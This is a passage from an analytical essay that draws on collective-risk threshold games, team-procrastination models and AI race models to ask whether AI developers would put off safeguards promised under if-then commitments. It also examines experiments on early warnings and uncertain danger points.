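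A group can therefore still fail in the last round, with or without slack, unless it has already reached the target. If it has no slack, a single mistake or refusal is enough to make it fail. Some slack lets each player hope that the others will contribute.

### Personal procrastination

People also put things off when working alone. Economists often explain this by present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate burdens and benefits. *Procrastination with variable present bias* (2016) gives the example of a student who keeps postponing a homework assignment until the last day and ends up putting in far more effort than the best plan would have required.

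Suppose the assignment takes 10 hours today and one hour more for each day of delay, and the student gives future hours half the weight of today's. Ten hours today then feel worse than 11 tomorrow, which count as only 5.5, so the student puts it off. Tomorrow, the 11 hours count in full and 12 hours the day after count as only 6, so the student delays again, each day sincerely intending to start the next.

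Present bias probably has little to do with delay in the standard game. Players receive the money they keep only after the game ends, so paying early gives up no more immediate pleasure than paying late. Their reason to wait is strategic, since somebody else may pay or they may learn that paying is pointless, and a perfectly patient player could have the same reason.

The cause of the delay affects what might help. A student with present bias regrets the delay and may welcome an earlier deadline, but a player who delays strategically may be acting sensibly and will stop only if waiting no longer brings an advantage. Giving the whole task to one person could separate the two causes, because strategic delay should then disappear while present bias would remain.

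The two can also occur together, with mixed effects. Gans and Landry (2016), in *Procrastination in Teams*, describe how procrastination by present-biased team members can amount to free-riding and endanger a deadline. But they also find conditions in which a naive, present-biased teammate helps the team perform at its best. In Cerrone's *Doing it when others do* (2021), present-biased people prefer to do an unpleasant task with someone else, which can reduce or worsen procrastination. Chakraborty and Fenig (2022), in *From Me to We*, found that teamwork reduced the tendency to delay, and that first-day productivity was significantly higher in both team treatments.

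### Teams working to a deadline

Economists have also studied strategic delay in teams whose members contribute effort rather than money. In Bonatti and Hörner's *Collaborating* (2011), partners work on a project without knowing how long it will take or whether it will succeed, and they cannot see each other's effort. Free-riding makes them work less and later, and the expected delay grows with the number of partners. Deadlines help, but better monitoring may not.

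In the model of Campbell, Ederer and Spinnewijn's *Delay and Deadlines* (2014), partners work harder when the deadline is near. Two partners each try to make a breakthrough, and one breakthrough is enough to make the project worth carrying out. A unit of effort costs *c*, and each moment without a result costs each partner *δ*. A partner who postpones a little work may never have to do it, because the other may succeed in the meantime. The expected saving is proportional to *c* times the other's effort. Postponing work also delays the project, at a cost proportional to *δ*. The saving equals the cost of delay when the other partner's effort is *δ*/*c*, so both partners work at that level while the deadline is far away. Near the deadline, the risk that neither will succeed in time is large enough that both work as hard as they can.

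In the model of Campbell and colleagues, the partners do almost no work until near the end if delay costs almost nothing (*δ*/*c* close to zero). This resembles the "fair rational" pattern, but the reasons differ. In their model, one partner's success makes the other's work unnecessary, whereas in a threshold game without slack, no player's payment can replace another's.

Close to the deadline, a partner who has made a breakthrough may also hide it so that the other keeps working and perhaps makes a second one. The project then goes ahead only at the deadline, even though it could have done so earlier.

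However, work can also come late without free-riding. In Külpmann's *Projects with uncertain requirements and deadlines* (2025), a team does not know how much effort its project needs, and the cost of effort rises with its square. The team's effort always rises just before the deadline, even if a planner chooses each member's effort for the good of the whole team. As time passes without success, the team still wants to do enough work to have a reasonable chance, but has less time to do it. Free-riding adds a separate problem, because the team's total effort is then usually less than would be best for the team and never more.

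Külpmann finds an equilibrium in which everyone works at a constant rate up to the deadline, provided the team knows how much work it needs and does not mind when the reward comes. Effort gets harder the more someone does at once, so a final sprint is harder than steady work. In the standard threshold game, by contrast, one payment of €4 costs a player as much as two payments of €2, so players have no financial reason to spread payments evenly. The strong delay in the simulations therefore depends partly on the assumption that cost is proportional to the amount paid.

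Theorists also disagree about remedies. Weinschenk (2016), in *Procrastination in teams and contract design*, finds that team members may delay to exploit their colleagues' later work, but that deadlines don't help if the team can write the best possible contracts and members can adjust their effort often. Well-designed contracts remedy the delay instead, sometimes by treating members differently.

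Schiavone, Cohen and McIlraith find a similar pattern in *It's Rational for AI Agents to Procrastinate*, which models artificial agents that must perform a costly action a certain number of times before a deadline. An agent that cannot observe the others' internal states tends to put the work off. Like the other models, this one shows that delay can be rational, but not that people delay for that reason.

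*Do Teams Procrastinate?* (Goerg, Kube and colleagues, 2016) tested the strategic explanation directly in an experiment. Pairs worked on a project that paid only if it succeeded. In one treatment, both partners chose their effort. In the other two, the experimenters fixed one partner's effort, either in every period or only shortly before the deadline. Some effort patterns looked like rational procrastination, but comparing the treatments suggested that these patterns came from players' concern for their partners rather than from the strategic motive in the models.

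## How far the game describes AI developers

Players in the standard game have reasons to wait because all six pay into one account, the deadline is fixed, and a payment benefits the payer only by helping to save everyone's money. AI developers work under different rules, some of which make delay more likely and others less likely.

| Element | In the standard game | Among AI developers |
|---|---|---|
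| Players | Six people with equal money | A few leading companies, or states, with unequal resources |
| Contributions | €0, €2 or €4 a round | Safeguard research, security, testing capacity and release time given up |
| Target | €120, known from the start | Adequate safeguards, though nobody knows exactly how much is enough |
| Deadline | The end of round ten | The arrival of the dangerous capability |
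| Shared loss | A 90 per cent chance of losing all savings | A catastrophe that may harm the developers along with everyone else |

The players can be companies or states, depending on the question. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) treats the United States and China as the two main players. Companies are the natural choice here because they make the if-then commitments.

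The common account is the weakest part of the comparison. An if-then commitment is one company's promise about its own models. No rival can pay for that company's security, so a developer can't hope, as a player can, that someone else will cover its share. It may still fear that its spending will be wasted, because the capability that would trigger the commitment might never appear.

Free-riding matters more for work that developers share, such as safety research. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies may do too little safety research because they bear the costs of safety measures while the benefits spread to everyone. Intellectual property can delay the spread of a finding, but researchers have usually published openly, so a developer that waits may get the results without doing the research itself.

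### A deadline that moves

Nobody knows when a dangerous capability will arrive. That alone should reduce delay, as an uncertain end date does in the game.

But developers can bring the deadline nearer by racing, which no player in the game can do. Suppose a group has paid €60 after five rounds, which is an even pace, and then learns that the game will end after round eight. It still needs €60 and can now pay at most €72, which leaves a margin of €12 instead of €60. A group that had paid only €30 would need €90 and could no longer succeed. Racing therefore makes a late start more dangerous, even if it doesn't make anyone start later.

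A developer can also postpone its deadline by pausing development, whereas players in the game cannot postpone the next round. If the developer is well ahead of its rivals, a pause postpones the deadline for everyone, but if a rival is three months behind, the postponement lasts about three months. A developer that expects to be able to pause has less reason to prepare early, so the option to pause makes delay in preparing more likely. It also makes that delay less harmful, provided that the developer actually pauses when needed.

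### Models of the race

Most formal models of AI competition are about the choice between speed and safety. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) assume that teams must complete a number of development steps to win a large prize. A team that ignores safety saves money and moves *s* times as fast, but it loses everything with probability *p*. A team can always be safe, always be unsafe, or start safe and then copy its rival's last move. Teams imitate whichever strategies have earned the most.

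When the prize is close enough to dwarf any earnings along the way, the results follow from two comparisons.

- Two safe teams split the prize. Two unsafe teams also split it, but they get there *s* times as fast and each loses its winnings with probability *p*. Both are better off safe if *s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, which means that *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*.
- An unsafe team beats a safe one and takes the whole prize. Against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, an unsafe team can expect three quarters of the prize before any setback, and a safe team one quarter. Safety spreads only if 3*s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, which means that *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*).

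If ignoring safety makes a team 1.5 times as fast, these limits are 33 and 78 per cent. Between these limits, all the teams would be better off if they were safe, but imitation leads them to be unsafe. Below 33 per cent, everyone gains from speed, and above 78 per cent, safety prevails without regulation. As the number of teams grows beyond two, the upper limit rises until there is no range above it, because a single unsafe team is enough to win the race. These results are the same if the setback falls on all the teams. But if the prize is far away, teams can be too cautious, and Han and colleagues would then encourage some of them to take more risk.

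Teams in this model choose between safe and unsafe work, and can neither pause nor do the safety work later. The model therefore helps explain why developers might neglect safety throughout, but does little to explain why they would leave it until the end. The same is true of an older model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates. In that model, each competitor chooses a single level of safety between 0 and 1, more safety means slower progress, and a disaster leaves everyone with nothing. Cutting safety improves a competitor's chance of winning and encourages the others to do the same.

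*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks. As the number of firms grows, each puts a larger share into speed. Beyond a certain number, they race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains in the UChicago News article *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". One firm can improve the outcome by credibly committing to go slower, because its rivals then slow down too. This result is more hopeful for if-then commitments, but it depends on the rivals believing the promise.

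### Does a greater danger slow the race?

In the 2008 experiment, groups paid more when the risk was higher. Theorists disagree about whether AI developers would respond in the same way.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a greater danger would not make developers wait. In Tan's model, two players decide when to release AGI, and the second to release gets almost nothing. Waiting offers no protection, because a disaster caused by the first player's system harms both players equally. The size of the disaster therefore cancels out when players compare moving first with moving second. Tan finds that a greater danger even widens the range of conditions in which players release a system at an expected loss.

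By Tan's account, a 2025 paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon finds the opposite. Two players can settle on mutual restraint if the danger outweighs the advantage of being first, and neither gains by breaking it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a similar result from a model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms can race for ever if the risk is low but not if it is high.

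*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) describes a game in which two developers decide whether to let AI systems improve themselves. A developer that goes ahead gains 1 but imposes an expected loss of *r* on each of them. If the losses add up and *r* is 3/4, each developer is better off by 1/4 if it goes ahead, whatever the other does. But if both go ahead, each loses 1/2. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which self-interest leads both players to a worse outcome than if neither had gone ahead.

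Now suppose the second developer to go ahead adds no further danger, and *r* is 3/2. If its rival holds back, a developer should hold back too, since it would lose 1/2 by going ahead. If its rival goes ahead, it loses 3/2 by holding back but only 1/2 by joining in. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, mutual restraint and a race, much as the collective-risk dilemma has two kinds of equilibrium.

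Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will accelerate by default, while Abraham and colleagues let the players choose before it starts. So they may disagree less about the logic than about which of the two outcomes developers are already in. The cancellation also assumes that one developer's caution does not make a disaster less likely. In the threshold game, a payment leaves the risk unchanged only when the group will miss or reach the threshold regardless.

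If developers are already racing, they will tend to put money and staff into moving faster and to develop safeguards later than they otherwise would. If they still expect restraint from one another, fear of a shared disaster gives each a reason to prepare.

### The sum and the weakest effort

The standard game adds contributions together, so €4 from one player counts the same as €4 from another. This rule is wrong for some dangers. If thieves can cause a catastrophe with one stolen model, strong security at four companies does not make up for poor security at a fifth.

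Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguishes three rules by which individual efforts can produce a public good. Under the sum rule, the group gets the total of what its members provide. Under the weakest-link rule, it gets the smallest amount any member provides, as when each person maintains one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, it gets the largest amount, as when one person's success is enough for everyone. Hirshleifer shows that people underprovide weakest-link goods much less than sum goods, and best-shot goods more than sum goods. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested all three rules and found free-riding in the predicted order.

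Free-riding is rare under the weakest-link rule because no member can make up for another's missing share. Security against theft and limits on deployment come close to this rule once several developers have the dangerous capability, so developers should be less likely to delay these measures in the hope that others will act. Safety research is closer to the best-shot rule, since one good method can serve everyone, so developers should be most tempted to wait there.

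Less free-riding does not make success more likely, though. If each developer independently has a 90 per cent chance of having its safeguards ready in time, the chance that all of them will be ready is 59 per cent with five developers and 19 per cent with 16, the number of companies that signed up at Seoul. A threshold group with no slack is in the same position, and AI safety has no slack from the start when it follows the weakest-link rule.

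A careful developer may also conclude that its own effort is wasted if a careless one will cause the harm anyway. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome, a problem called the unilateralist's curse. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) argues that even if OpenAI dealt with every risk from its own systems, other companies might still deploy dangerous ones. This gives developers a reason to wait and see what others do. That reason is weaker for a developer that reaches a given capability first, since for a time only its own safeguards matter.

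### What a developer gains by acting or waiting

A payment in the standard game never benefits the payer more than anyone else, but a safeguard often benefits the developer that adopts it more than others. Security protects a model that may have been very expensive to train, and a developer whose product causes harm can lose customers. Developers should therefore be less inclined to put off safeguards that also serve their business. This incentive is weaker for safeguards that few customers would pay for, such as testing whether a model can help a novice build a biological weapon.

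Blomquist and colleagues add that safety work and capability work often overlap. Some safety measures also make a model more capable, which gives a developer a reason to start on them early but may cause the dangerous capability to arrive sooner. Others may not be possible until AI is more advanced.

Developers can also learn more by waiting than players in the game can. A player who waits learns only what the others have paid, because the target and the cost of reaching it are fixed. A developer who waits may learn whether the capability is coming at all and which safeguards work, and safeguards may become cheaper to develop. These advantages make delay more likely and sometimes justify it.

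Suppose, for illustration, that safeguards cost 100 today and 70 in a year, and there is a 20 per cent chance that by then tests will show they aren't needed. Waiting reduces the expected cost to 56, a saving of 44. If there is also a 10 per cent chance that the capability will arrive during the year, before the safeguards are in place, waiting is worthwhile only if the developer's resulting loss would be below 440. A developer that bears a tenth of the harm, while other people bear the rest, will wait even if the total harm would be almost 4,400.

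Tan describes a standard result in economics that uncertainty encourages firms to postpone investments they can't reverse. Postponing the release of a dangerous model is cautious, but postponing safeguards can leave the developer exposed. Competition weakens the case for postponing a release, because a rival may release first, but the reasons for postponing safeguards remain.

### Few players who can talk

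There are few leading developers, which should help. Small groups did better in simulations of the threshold game, and both Han and colleagues and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more competitors mean more danger. But the number of players depends on whom one counts. A 2020 survey cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

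Developers can also talk to each other, which most players in these experiments can't do. In Tavoni and colleagues' experiment, groups that could exchange pledges succeeded more often, although the difference among equal players could easily be due to chance. If-then commitments are a kind of pledge, and an opportunity to make one should reduce delay.

After each round, players in the game see exactly what the others have paid, whereas developers see one another's published policies but much less of the work behind them. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms find it harder to keep to a slower pace when capabilities are hidden, which suggests that this difference matters. Pledges may help developers less than they helped Tavoni's players, who could check within minutes whether the others had kept them.

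### When the benefit comes later or goes to others

Players in the standard game lose their own money the same day. The harm from an AI model might come years after its developer skimped on safeguards, and most of the victims might have no connection with the company.

*Intra- and intergenerational discounting in the climate game* (Jacquet, Hagel and colleagues, 2013) reports the oak-tree experiment mentioned earlier, which moved the reward further into the future. The experiment kept the standard target and number of rounds, but offered each player an extra €45, which they would probably lose if their group missed the target. The Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection* (2013) gives the results.

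| When the reward came | Groups that succeeded | Average group total |
|---|---|---|
| The next day | 7 of 10 | €108 |
| Seven weeks later | 4 of 10 | €83 |
| As newly planted oak trees, for future generations | 0 of 11 | €57 |

Cloos and Greiff describe the middle delay as seven days and count 11 groups in that treatment, so the details are uncertain. With so few groups, the fall from seven successes to four could be chance, but the fall to none is very unlikely to be. In the oak tree treatment, the benefit came decades later and also went mostly to other people, so we cannot tell from the experiment which difference mattered more.

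Most of the failed groups must have missed the target by a wide margin. Each successful group paid at least €120, so the failed groups must have paid €80 or less on average when the reward came the next day, and about €58 or less when it came after seven weeks. With the oak trees, the average group paid less than half the target. These totals do not show when players paid, but they suggest that people who gain little from success tend to give up on the target altogether.

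That would be a different problem from the one if-then commitments seem to face. A developer that cared little about harm to others would probably never do enough, rather than leave its safeguards until the last moment and fall just short. An earlier trigger would then help only if somebody enforced it. On the other hand, developers would suffer from the worst disasters too, and they have reputations to protect. According to Edge's *Delayed Gratification Hurts Climate Change Cooperation*, Jacquet's groups probably cooperated less than they would have with punishment, reputation or the threat of shame.

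### What small experiments can show

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 338 people online to play in pairs as rival companies developing AI. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and immediately paid more. The race lasted nine rounds on average, and the player who had gone further won a prize of 100 units. A winner who had made unsafe choices could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the treatment, for players who had chosen unsafe development every time, and lower for those who had chosen it only some of the time.

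Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, and that people who disliked risk would be more careful in general. The data supported neither prediction. In further analysis, they found that players tended to follow their rivals. For a player who was level with the rival and had just played safe, the odds of choosing unsafe development were about 80 per cent higher if the rival had just chosen it.

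Players who were behind also chose unsafe development more often than players who were ahead, but this result is less certain. Its statistical significance depended on which other factors the analysis included. The rules may also partly explain it, because only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, so a player who was losing risked little by choosing unsafe development. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that these later findings were exploratory and do not establish cause.

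The experiment shares other limits with the collective-risk games. Players meet once, for small sums, under rules explained to them, while companies deal with one another for years, answer to investors and governments, and decide through many people with different interests. In the race experiment, the risk also fell only on the player who took it, whereas the danger that if-then commitments address would fall on others as well. None of these experiments can show how many months late an AI company would be, or how often it would fail.

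Experiments with the game are useful for testing explanations. When two treatments differ in only one feature, such as whether players can make pledges, a large enough difference in results shows that the feature can affect how people behave. Experiments can also show that a theory predicts poorly, as when real players delayed much less than simulated ones. They don't establish whether companies would respond in the same direction. That is more plausible for simple reactions, such as matching what a rival does, than for anything that depends on the exact payoffs.

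Companies and states can pause, punish others and sign contracts, none of which the six students in the game could do. The students' failure to reach a known target by a known deadline therefore does not show that companies facing an unknown one have no chance.

### Where the comparison holds

The threshold game describes AI developers best when they need to build something together, such as reliable tests or methods for controlling a model, and any of them could do more of the work if another did less. They must also expect to suffer badly, and fairly soon, if the work falls short. Finally, they must be unable to put off the deadline, because pausing would do them too much harm or rivals are too close behind. Under those conditions, developers have the same reasons to wait as the game's players, and starting late leaves them just as exposed to one another's mistakes.

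A company's own security fits the game less well. Nobody else can provide it, so the company's reasons for delay are the cost, the hope that it will prove unnecessary, and the pressure to keep up with rivals. The game's reasoning about slack still applies, because a company that starts late has less room for error whatever its reason for waiting.

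## What happens when the warning comes midway

Developers don't know how much safety work is enough or how long they have to do it, and a few experimenters have built similar uncertainty into the game. They give players only a range for the total contribution that will keep them safe, and in some cases tell them halfway through that it is probably higher than they had thought. This warning is the closest laboratory counterpart of a capability trigger.

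When players don't know the required sum, they can't aim for it. They find out only after the last round whether they have paid enough to avoid the danger.

### A danger point that moves closer

Hurlstone, White and Newell (2026), in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, recruited 750 people in Britain through an online platform and put them into groups of five. Each player had 40 tokens, worth 50p each, and could pay 0, 2 or 4 tokens in each of ten rounds. If the group paid too little, every player lost 90 per cent of their remaining tokens. The average loss is the same as in the standard game, where players face a 90 per cent risk of losing everything.

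The experiment had six treatments with 25 groups in each. In two, players knew the exact sum they needed, either 100 or 150 tokens. In another two, they knew only a range, from 50 to 150 or from 100 to 200, and a computer drew the danger point at random from that range at the end. Groups in the last two treatments also began with the range from 50 to 150. After round five, they received an unexpected message that the danger point now lay between 135 and 165 (the rough warning) or between 145 and 155 (the precise warning).

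| Told at the start | Told after round five | Median group total | Groups that paid at least 100 | Groups that paid at least 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 100 | Nothing new | 108 | 100% | — |
| 50 to 150 | Nothing new | 114 | 80% | — |
| Exactly 150 | Nothing new | 152 | nearly all | 64% |
| 100 to 200 | Nothing new | 142 | nearly all | 28% |
| 50 to 150 | 135 to 165 | 140 | 96% (published as 90%) | 28% |
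| 50 to 150 | 145 to 155 | 148 | 100% | 36% |

Hurlstone and colleagues report that 90 per cent of groups with the rough warning contributed at least 100 tokens. This figure must be wrong, because there were 25 such groups, and 22 would be 88 per cent and 23 would be 92. The correct figure is probably 96 per cent, or 24 groups, which fits the reported p-value of 0.190 for the comparison with the unwarned groups, 20 of which reached 100 tokens. The error does not affect the results at 150 tokens.

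The warnings clearly raised contributions. Before round six, the warned groups had contributed about as much as the groups whose range for the danger point stayed at 50 to 150. Afterwards they contributed significantly more than those groups, and also more than the groups that had known from the start that the danger point lay between 100 and 200. Yet only seven of the 25 groups with the rough warning and only nine of those with the precise one reached 150 tokens, compared with 16 of the groups that knew the exact figure from the start.

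That comparison suggests that hearing late does harm, but the evidence is stronger for the rough warning than for the precise one. Hurlstone and colleagues did not compare the warned groups with those that knew the exact figure. By the test they use elsewhere, a gap as large as the one between 16 groups and seven, for the rough warning, would arise by chance about 2 per cent of the time, compared with about 9 per cent for the gap between 16 and nine, for the precise warning.

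But the warned groups did no worse than groups with early but vague knowledge. Among those told "100 to 200" before round one, seven out of 25 reached 150, the same number as after the rough warning. If only a vague estimate is available early on, a clearer warning at half-time may do just as well, though with so few groups a fairly large difference could have gone unnoticed. The result also depends on using 150 as the measure. Under the actual rules, a group that paid the median total had a 43 per cent chance of being safe with the range from 100 to 200, compared with 19 per cent after the rough warning and 36 per cent after the precise one. A group that ends slightly below the middle of the range has a better chance of being safe when the range is wide.

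The warnings may have been more useful against the danger that groups originally expected. Of the 50 warned groups, 49 reached 100 tokens, compared with 20 of the 25 unwarned groups. A trigger that requires more than people manage to do may therefore still get them to do enough if the danger turns out to be milder.

### Why the warned groups fell short

Five players can contribute at most 20 tokens a round between them, so after a warning at the end of round five they can add at most 100 in the five remaining rounds. Groups that expected a danger point of about 100 had contributed roughly 60 tokens by then. To reach 150 they needed another 90, or 18 a round. That left 10 tokens of slack, so they could miss only two of the 25 remaining contributions of 4 tokens. A group that had known the exact figure and kept an even pace would have contributed 75 tokens by then and could have missed six.

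A group that had paid 50 tokens, an even pace towards 100, could reach 150 only if every player paid the maximum in every remaining round. After the rough warning, even a group with 60 tokens could not make itself completely safe, because it could reach at most 160 and the danger point might be as high as 165.

Given these limits, people responded strongly. The median totals in Hurlstone and colleagues' supplement imply that a typical group contributed between 80 and 90 of the 100 tokens it still could. Hurlstone and colleagues observe that warned groups did not reach the totals that would have been best for the group as a whole, which were 165 tokens after the rough warning and 155 after the precise one. But most groups probably could not have reached 165, so falling short of it is not evidence that they were unwilling to contribute.

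Some of the failures after the precise warning were very narrow. Group totals are always even numbers, so if the middle group of 25 ended at 148 and nine reached 150, at least four groups must have ended at 148, a single payment of 2 tokens short. Those groups still had a chance of being safe, but only four in 11, because the danger point might have been as low as 145.

Lack of time does not explain every failure. Nine of the 25 groups that knew from the start that they needed exactly 150 tokens also fell short, while every group that needed 100 succeeded. Hurlstone and colleagues believe this is the first experimental evidence that knowing the exact figure may not be enough when the figure is high. A player who pays a fair share of 150 keeps 10 tokens, and one who pays a fair share of 100 keeps 20. If nobody pays, each player keeps 4. Players therefore gain much less from reaching the higher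 sum, and they start with half the slack.

Many warned groups did not aim for 150 tokens. Before round six, every player proposed a total for the group and pledged a personal amount, neither binding. Proposals and pledges rose after the warnings, but the typical proposal and the typical sum of pledges stayed below 150.

AI companies face a limit similar to the cap on payments, because they can hire and train security staff only so fast, and checking a safeguard takes time however much money is available. If the work left when a trigger is reached would take 90 per cent of the warning time even at the fastest possible pace, two or three ordinary setbacks are enough to make a company late unless it pauses.

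### A warning with room to respond

In an earlier experiment, the same researchers gave players a more precise estimate of the danger point without raising the estimate. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) describe it in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. Forty groups of six students and staff at an Australian university played by almost the standard rules, with $40 per player. Ten groups knew they needed $120. The other 30 knew only that the danger point lay somewhere between $0 and $240, and 20 of these received a narrower range before round six.

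| What the group knew | Average group total | Groups that paid at least $120 | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly $120 | $119.00 | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101.40 | 3 of 10 | 42% |
| $0 to $240, then $84 to $156 | $109.40 | 4 of 10 | 38% |
| $0 to $240, then $108 to $132 | $124.20 | 7 of 10 | 61% |

The first warning cut the width of the range by 70 per cent and made no clear difference. The second cut it by 90 per cent, and payments in the second half rose to about the level of the groups that had known the figure all along. Payments peaked in round six, then declined until a slight recovery in the last round. More groups also reached $120, seven compared with three, but with ten groups in each treatment, that difference could be chance.

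These groups had far more room to respond than those in the 2026 experiment. A group that had paid $55 by half-time needed another $65 to reach $120 and could still pay up to $120 more, so its slack was $55. After a precise warning, seven out of ten groups reached the middle of the new range, compared with nine out of 25 in the 2026 experiment, where groups had almost no slack. This is probably the best available indication of how much lateness harms a group that receives good information, but the two experiments also differed in their participants, group sizes and the share of their money that players needed to give up.

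People were still not careful when they had both room and precision. The danger point was somewhere between $108 and $132, so a group could make itself completely safe by paying $132, or $22 a player. Only two of the ten groups paid that much. Most aimed for about $120, which left them with roughly an even chance of losing nearly everything.

The payoffs help to explain this. If all six players pay $20, each can expect to keep $11.36 on average. If all six add a $2 margin of safety, each keeps $18 for certain. But a player who pays the extra $2 alone raises the group's chance of safety by only eight percentage points and can expect $11.52, only 16 cents more than without it. Developers in the same position would prepare for the danger that the tests suggest is most likely, without adding a margin in case the tests understate it.

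Neither experiment shows how a warning affects people who have promised in advance to act on it. Participants did not expect the messages and had no obligation to act on them. Hurlstone and colleagues think that advance knowledge of a warning might make it more effective but might also encourage wishful thinking, and they leave the question to further experiments.

### How precise a warning has to be

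People ignore a range from $84 to $156 but respond to one from $108 to $132 because a single payment improves the odds more when the range is narrower. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predict a dividing line, with groups cooperating when uncertainty about the danger point is small and failing to when it is large.

The experiment tested this with groups of ten players, who each decided only once. Each player could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 and ten expensive ones at €1. Every chip returned €0.05 to each member of the group, but if the group bought fewer chips than the danger point, each player lost €15. The danger point was 150 chips on average in every treatment, so groups needed many expensive chips to reach it.

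If the range is 10 chips wide and the group's total already lies inside it, one more chip raises the group's chance of safety by about 10 percentage points. A tenth of €15 is €1.50, and the ordinary return adds €0.05, so the buyer gets back about €1.55 on average for a chip that cost €1. If the range is 20 chips wide, the buyer gets back only about €0.80. The table shows these values beside the results, as Hurlstone and colleagues summarise them in their 2025 article.

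| Danger point | Value to the buyer of one more €1 chip | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it completes the total | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 |

By this calculation, the dividing line falls at a width of about 16 chips, and the results change there as predicted. The group as a whole would gain from buying more chips in every row, since even in the last one a €1 chip is worth €2 to the ten players together. Beyond the dividing line, however, each player does better by leaving the purchase to somebody else, so uncertainty brings back the free-riding that a known target removes.

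How precise a trigger must be depends on the stakes. If the players had stood to lose €1.50 instead of €15, they would have had a reason to buy only if the range was no wider than about 1.6 chips. A developer that bears only a tenth of the harm from a catastrophe would likewise need a warning about ten times as precise before it was in its own interest to act. The experimental results also conflict on how much precision is enough. A range of 10 per cent on either side of the middle raised payments in the 2025 experiment, but with a range of that relative width (135 to 165), none of Barrett and Dannenberg's groups avoided the loss.

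Cooperation also depends on what people are uncertain about. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) found that groups who knew where the danger point was still cooperated when they didn't know how large the loss would be, but cooperation collapsed when the danger point was uncertain. AI developers may therefore be able to agree on safeguards without agreeing on how bad a catastrophe would be. Uncertainty about which capability would make one possible is the greater obstacle, and a trigger based on an imprecise test doesn't remove it.

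Uncertainty does less damage when people play over several rounds and can see what the others pay. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2015) report in *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* that every group succeeded when it knew the exact threshold, and that groups generally did worse when the threshold was uncertain. Hurlstone and colleagues put the average chance of avoiding the loss in that experiment at about 42 per cent when the threshold could lie anywhere between €0 and €240. That is low, but the chance was close to zero in Barrett and Dannenberg's single round with the widest range. In the 2026 experiment, groups with the range from 50 to 150 paid about as much as those that knew they needed exactly 100.

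All these players knew that every value in the range was equally likely, but developers don't know the odds. The same team's *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) also covers ambiguous danger points, for which players don't know how likely each value is, and ambiguity harmed cooperation too. It also describes older research on shared resources, in which people who were less certain of the amount available tended to overestimate it and take too much. Developers may make the same error with an imprecise trigger if they assume that the danger lies at the far end of the range.

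It is hard to make a warning both early and precise. Hurlstone and colleagues point out that the best way to locate a danger point is to get closer to it, by which time it may be too late to avoid crossing it. A developer that waits for a test result clear enough to persuade everyone may end up like the groups with the precise warning, knowing almost exactly what it needs but having almost no slack. An early but vague trigger leaves more time but gives each developer less reason to use it. In the 2026 experiment, neither the late, precise warning nor the early, vague one did well. A warning that was both late and vague did no worse than the early, vague one in the number of groups that reached 150, but it left the median group with the lowest chance of being safe.

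### When nobody knows which round is the last

A trigger can also be imprecise about time. Fernández Domingos and colleagues ran other treatments of their 2020 experiment in which the players knew the target but not when the game would end. These players paid earlier than those with a known deadline, but they shared the burden less equally. Their payments also depended more on what the others had just paid. When the end was highly uncertain, fewer groups seemed to succeed.

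When the game might end early, groups can respond sensibly by starting to contribute sooner and still fail more often, because their task is harder. Under the standard rules, a group that keeps an even pace has paid €96 after eight rounds, so it fails if the game stops there. To be sure of reaching €120 by round eight, it must pay €15 a round. If the game might end after round six, it must pay €20 of the €24 it can pay each round, and it begins with €24 of slack instead of €120.

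Developers may therefore not be ready in time, even if an unknown date makes them begin early. The unequal payments may also matter if the more cautious companies do most of the early work on shared safety problems and come to resent it.

### What the pledges predicted

If-then commitments resemble pledges, so it helps to know which of the players' pledges were reliable. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change*, asked players for non-binding proposals and pledges before the single decision in their chip game. When groups knew that they needed 150 chips, their members proposed a total of 152 on average, pledged 15 each, and bought 151 between them. Ninety-eight per cent of these players bought at least as many chips as they had pledged.

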